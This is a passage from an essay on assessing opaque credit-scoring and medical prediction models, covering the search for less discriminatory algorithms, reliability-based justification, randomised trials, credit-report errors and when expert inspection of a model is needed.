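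The alternative is often slightly less accurate, and the law does not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes several working rules. Some lenders consider alternatives within one or two percentage points of the original model's performance, and some accept any that fall within its margin of error. Others require only that the alternative outperform an earlier version of their own system. The same model can pass one of these rules and fail another, and practitioners want clearer guidance from regulators.

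A search for a less discriminatory algorithm can also go on indefinitely. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, discusses proposals to limit the time and resources a lender must spend on the search. It also recommends comparing different families of models for fairness, as developers already do for accuracy early in a project.

Outsiders have a much harder task. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that in American employment cases the worker has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The straightforward ways to find one require the employer's trained model or much of its training data, which the worker is unlikely to have. The paper therefore looks for ways to use experiments with smaller models to estimate what a large one could achieve. A record of the alternatives the developer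 tried would be far more practical for most applicants.

### Relying on a model that nobody understands

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies moods is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that medicine often depends on evidence that a treatment works rather than an understanding of why. Theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong. London therefore thought that insisting on explainable models could harm patients if those models were less accurate.

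The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a similar view in 2021, which they called computational reliabilism. They argued that a doctor may be justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes formal checks of the software, tests of whether small changes upset the results, a history of successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. However, they denied that a prediction's reliability is enough to justify acting on it. Similarly, a lender with excellent evidence that pears predict default could still need a separate argument that it may use them.

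Kroll also thought that careful validation and experiments matter more than detailed accounts of a model's workings, but wanted validation to check more than past accuracy. For example, Kroll thought a lender should reject a model that relied on borrowers' clothes, even if well-dressed people do repay more often. Good clothes, like the suits in the earlier example, do not make anyone creditworthy. An assessor needs some idea of causes to recognise this, so even the validation Kroll favoured depends partly on human knowledge.

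A test on records held back from training, like the one on the furniture shop's purchases, can expose a coincidence in the training data but not a fault that all the records share. The asthma pattern would therefore have passed. Lenders' records also don't show whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Experiments can overcome both difficulties. A lender could accept a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse. If the model predicts that 40% of them will default and only 15% do, the lender has evidence that the model overestimates their risk, which its old records could not provide. However, the lender has to bear the losses from the experiment, and the result may become outdated when borrowers or economic conditions change.

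A randomised trial of a medical model would assign some patients to doctors who use it and others to doctors who don't, and then compare deaths. That would show whether using the model helps patients on average at the hospitals in the trial, but not whether every relationship in the model is sound. In the earlier example, sending pneumonia patients with asthma home raised their risk of death from 5% to 20%. If one patient in twenty has asthma, that adds 0.75 points to the overall death rate. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, chance alone would produce a larger difference more than half the time. If the model also saved one in a hundred of the other patients, it would reduce deaths overall, and the trial might lead hospitals to adopt it.

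Researchers could find the harm by comparing outcomes for patients with asthma separately. Each group would have about 50 such patients, with around ten deaths among those sent home and two or three among the rest. But if researchers made this comparison for each of 46 features, they should expect about one difference that striking by chance. Someone who already knew that asthma was dangerous would know to take the asthma difference seriously, and would have reason to look for it before the trial began.

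### One applicant's case

A model can pass all these tests and still treat a particular applicant badly. Gillis cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which 21% of consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of their three credit reports. If an applicant's report lists someone else's debt, the model may refuse her a loan even though its results are good on average. To challenge the refusal, she needs to know that the debt counted against her. Zerilli likewise thinks understandable explanations matter especially for challenges and appeals.

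That explanation also has to be accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that when an American lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives for a refusal must relate only to factors the system scored. A plausible reason that played no part in the score could lead the applicant to correct the wrong entry.

Sometimes there is no mistake to find. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that two equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person. In the example above, switching to the alternative model would spare at least 12 Black applicants a wrongful refusal but deny loans to at least 12 white applicants who would have repaid. The lender can defend the change as fairer overall, but it can't tell those white applicants that the new model's predictions about them are more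 accurate.

### When an assessor still has to read the model

How much these methods can replace inspection depends on what an assessor wants to know.

| Question | Best evidence | Does she need to read the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model predict well for people like those in the records? | A test on records held back from training | No |
| Does using it improve results? | A randomised trial | No |
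| Do similar borrowers of different races pay the same? | A test of its prices, with data on race | No |
| Could another model do less harm? | A search, or a record of earlier attempts | No |
| Why did the lender predict profit and not default? | A record of the developers' choices | No, and it would not help |
| Did a false debt count against this applicant? | An accurate account of her decision | Someone must be able to trace her result |
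| Has the model learned a dangerous pattern from the way hospitals treated past patients? | Inspection by someone who knows those hospitals, followed by a trial | Usually |

Premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim. Measurement is much better than intuition for determining how accurate a model is or how it treats different groups, and most of the developers' reasons can be learned only from a record. Gillis's results also show that inspecting features one at a time can miss what a regulator is looking for.

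The premise is more convincing for faults that appear in all the available records. A trial may reveal that something is wrong, but an expert who can read the model may notice the fault before anyone is hurt, as the pneumonia researchers did. A regulator with few staff could therefore ask every lender for test results and a record of the alternatives it tried. It could reserve expert inspection for models whose mistakes would be dangerous or would never appear in the lender's own data.
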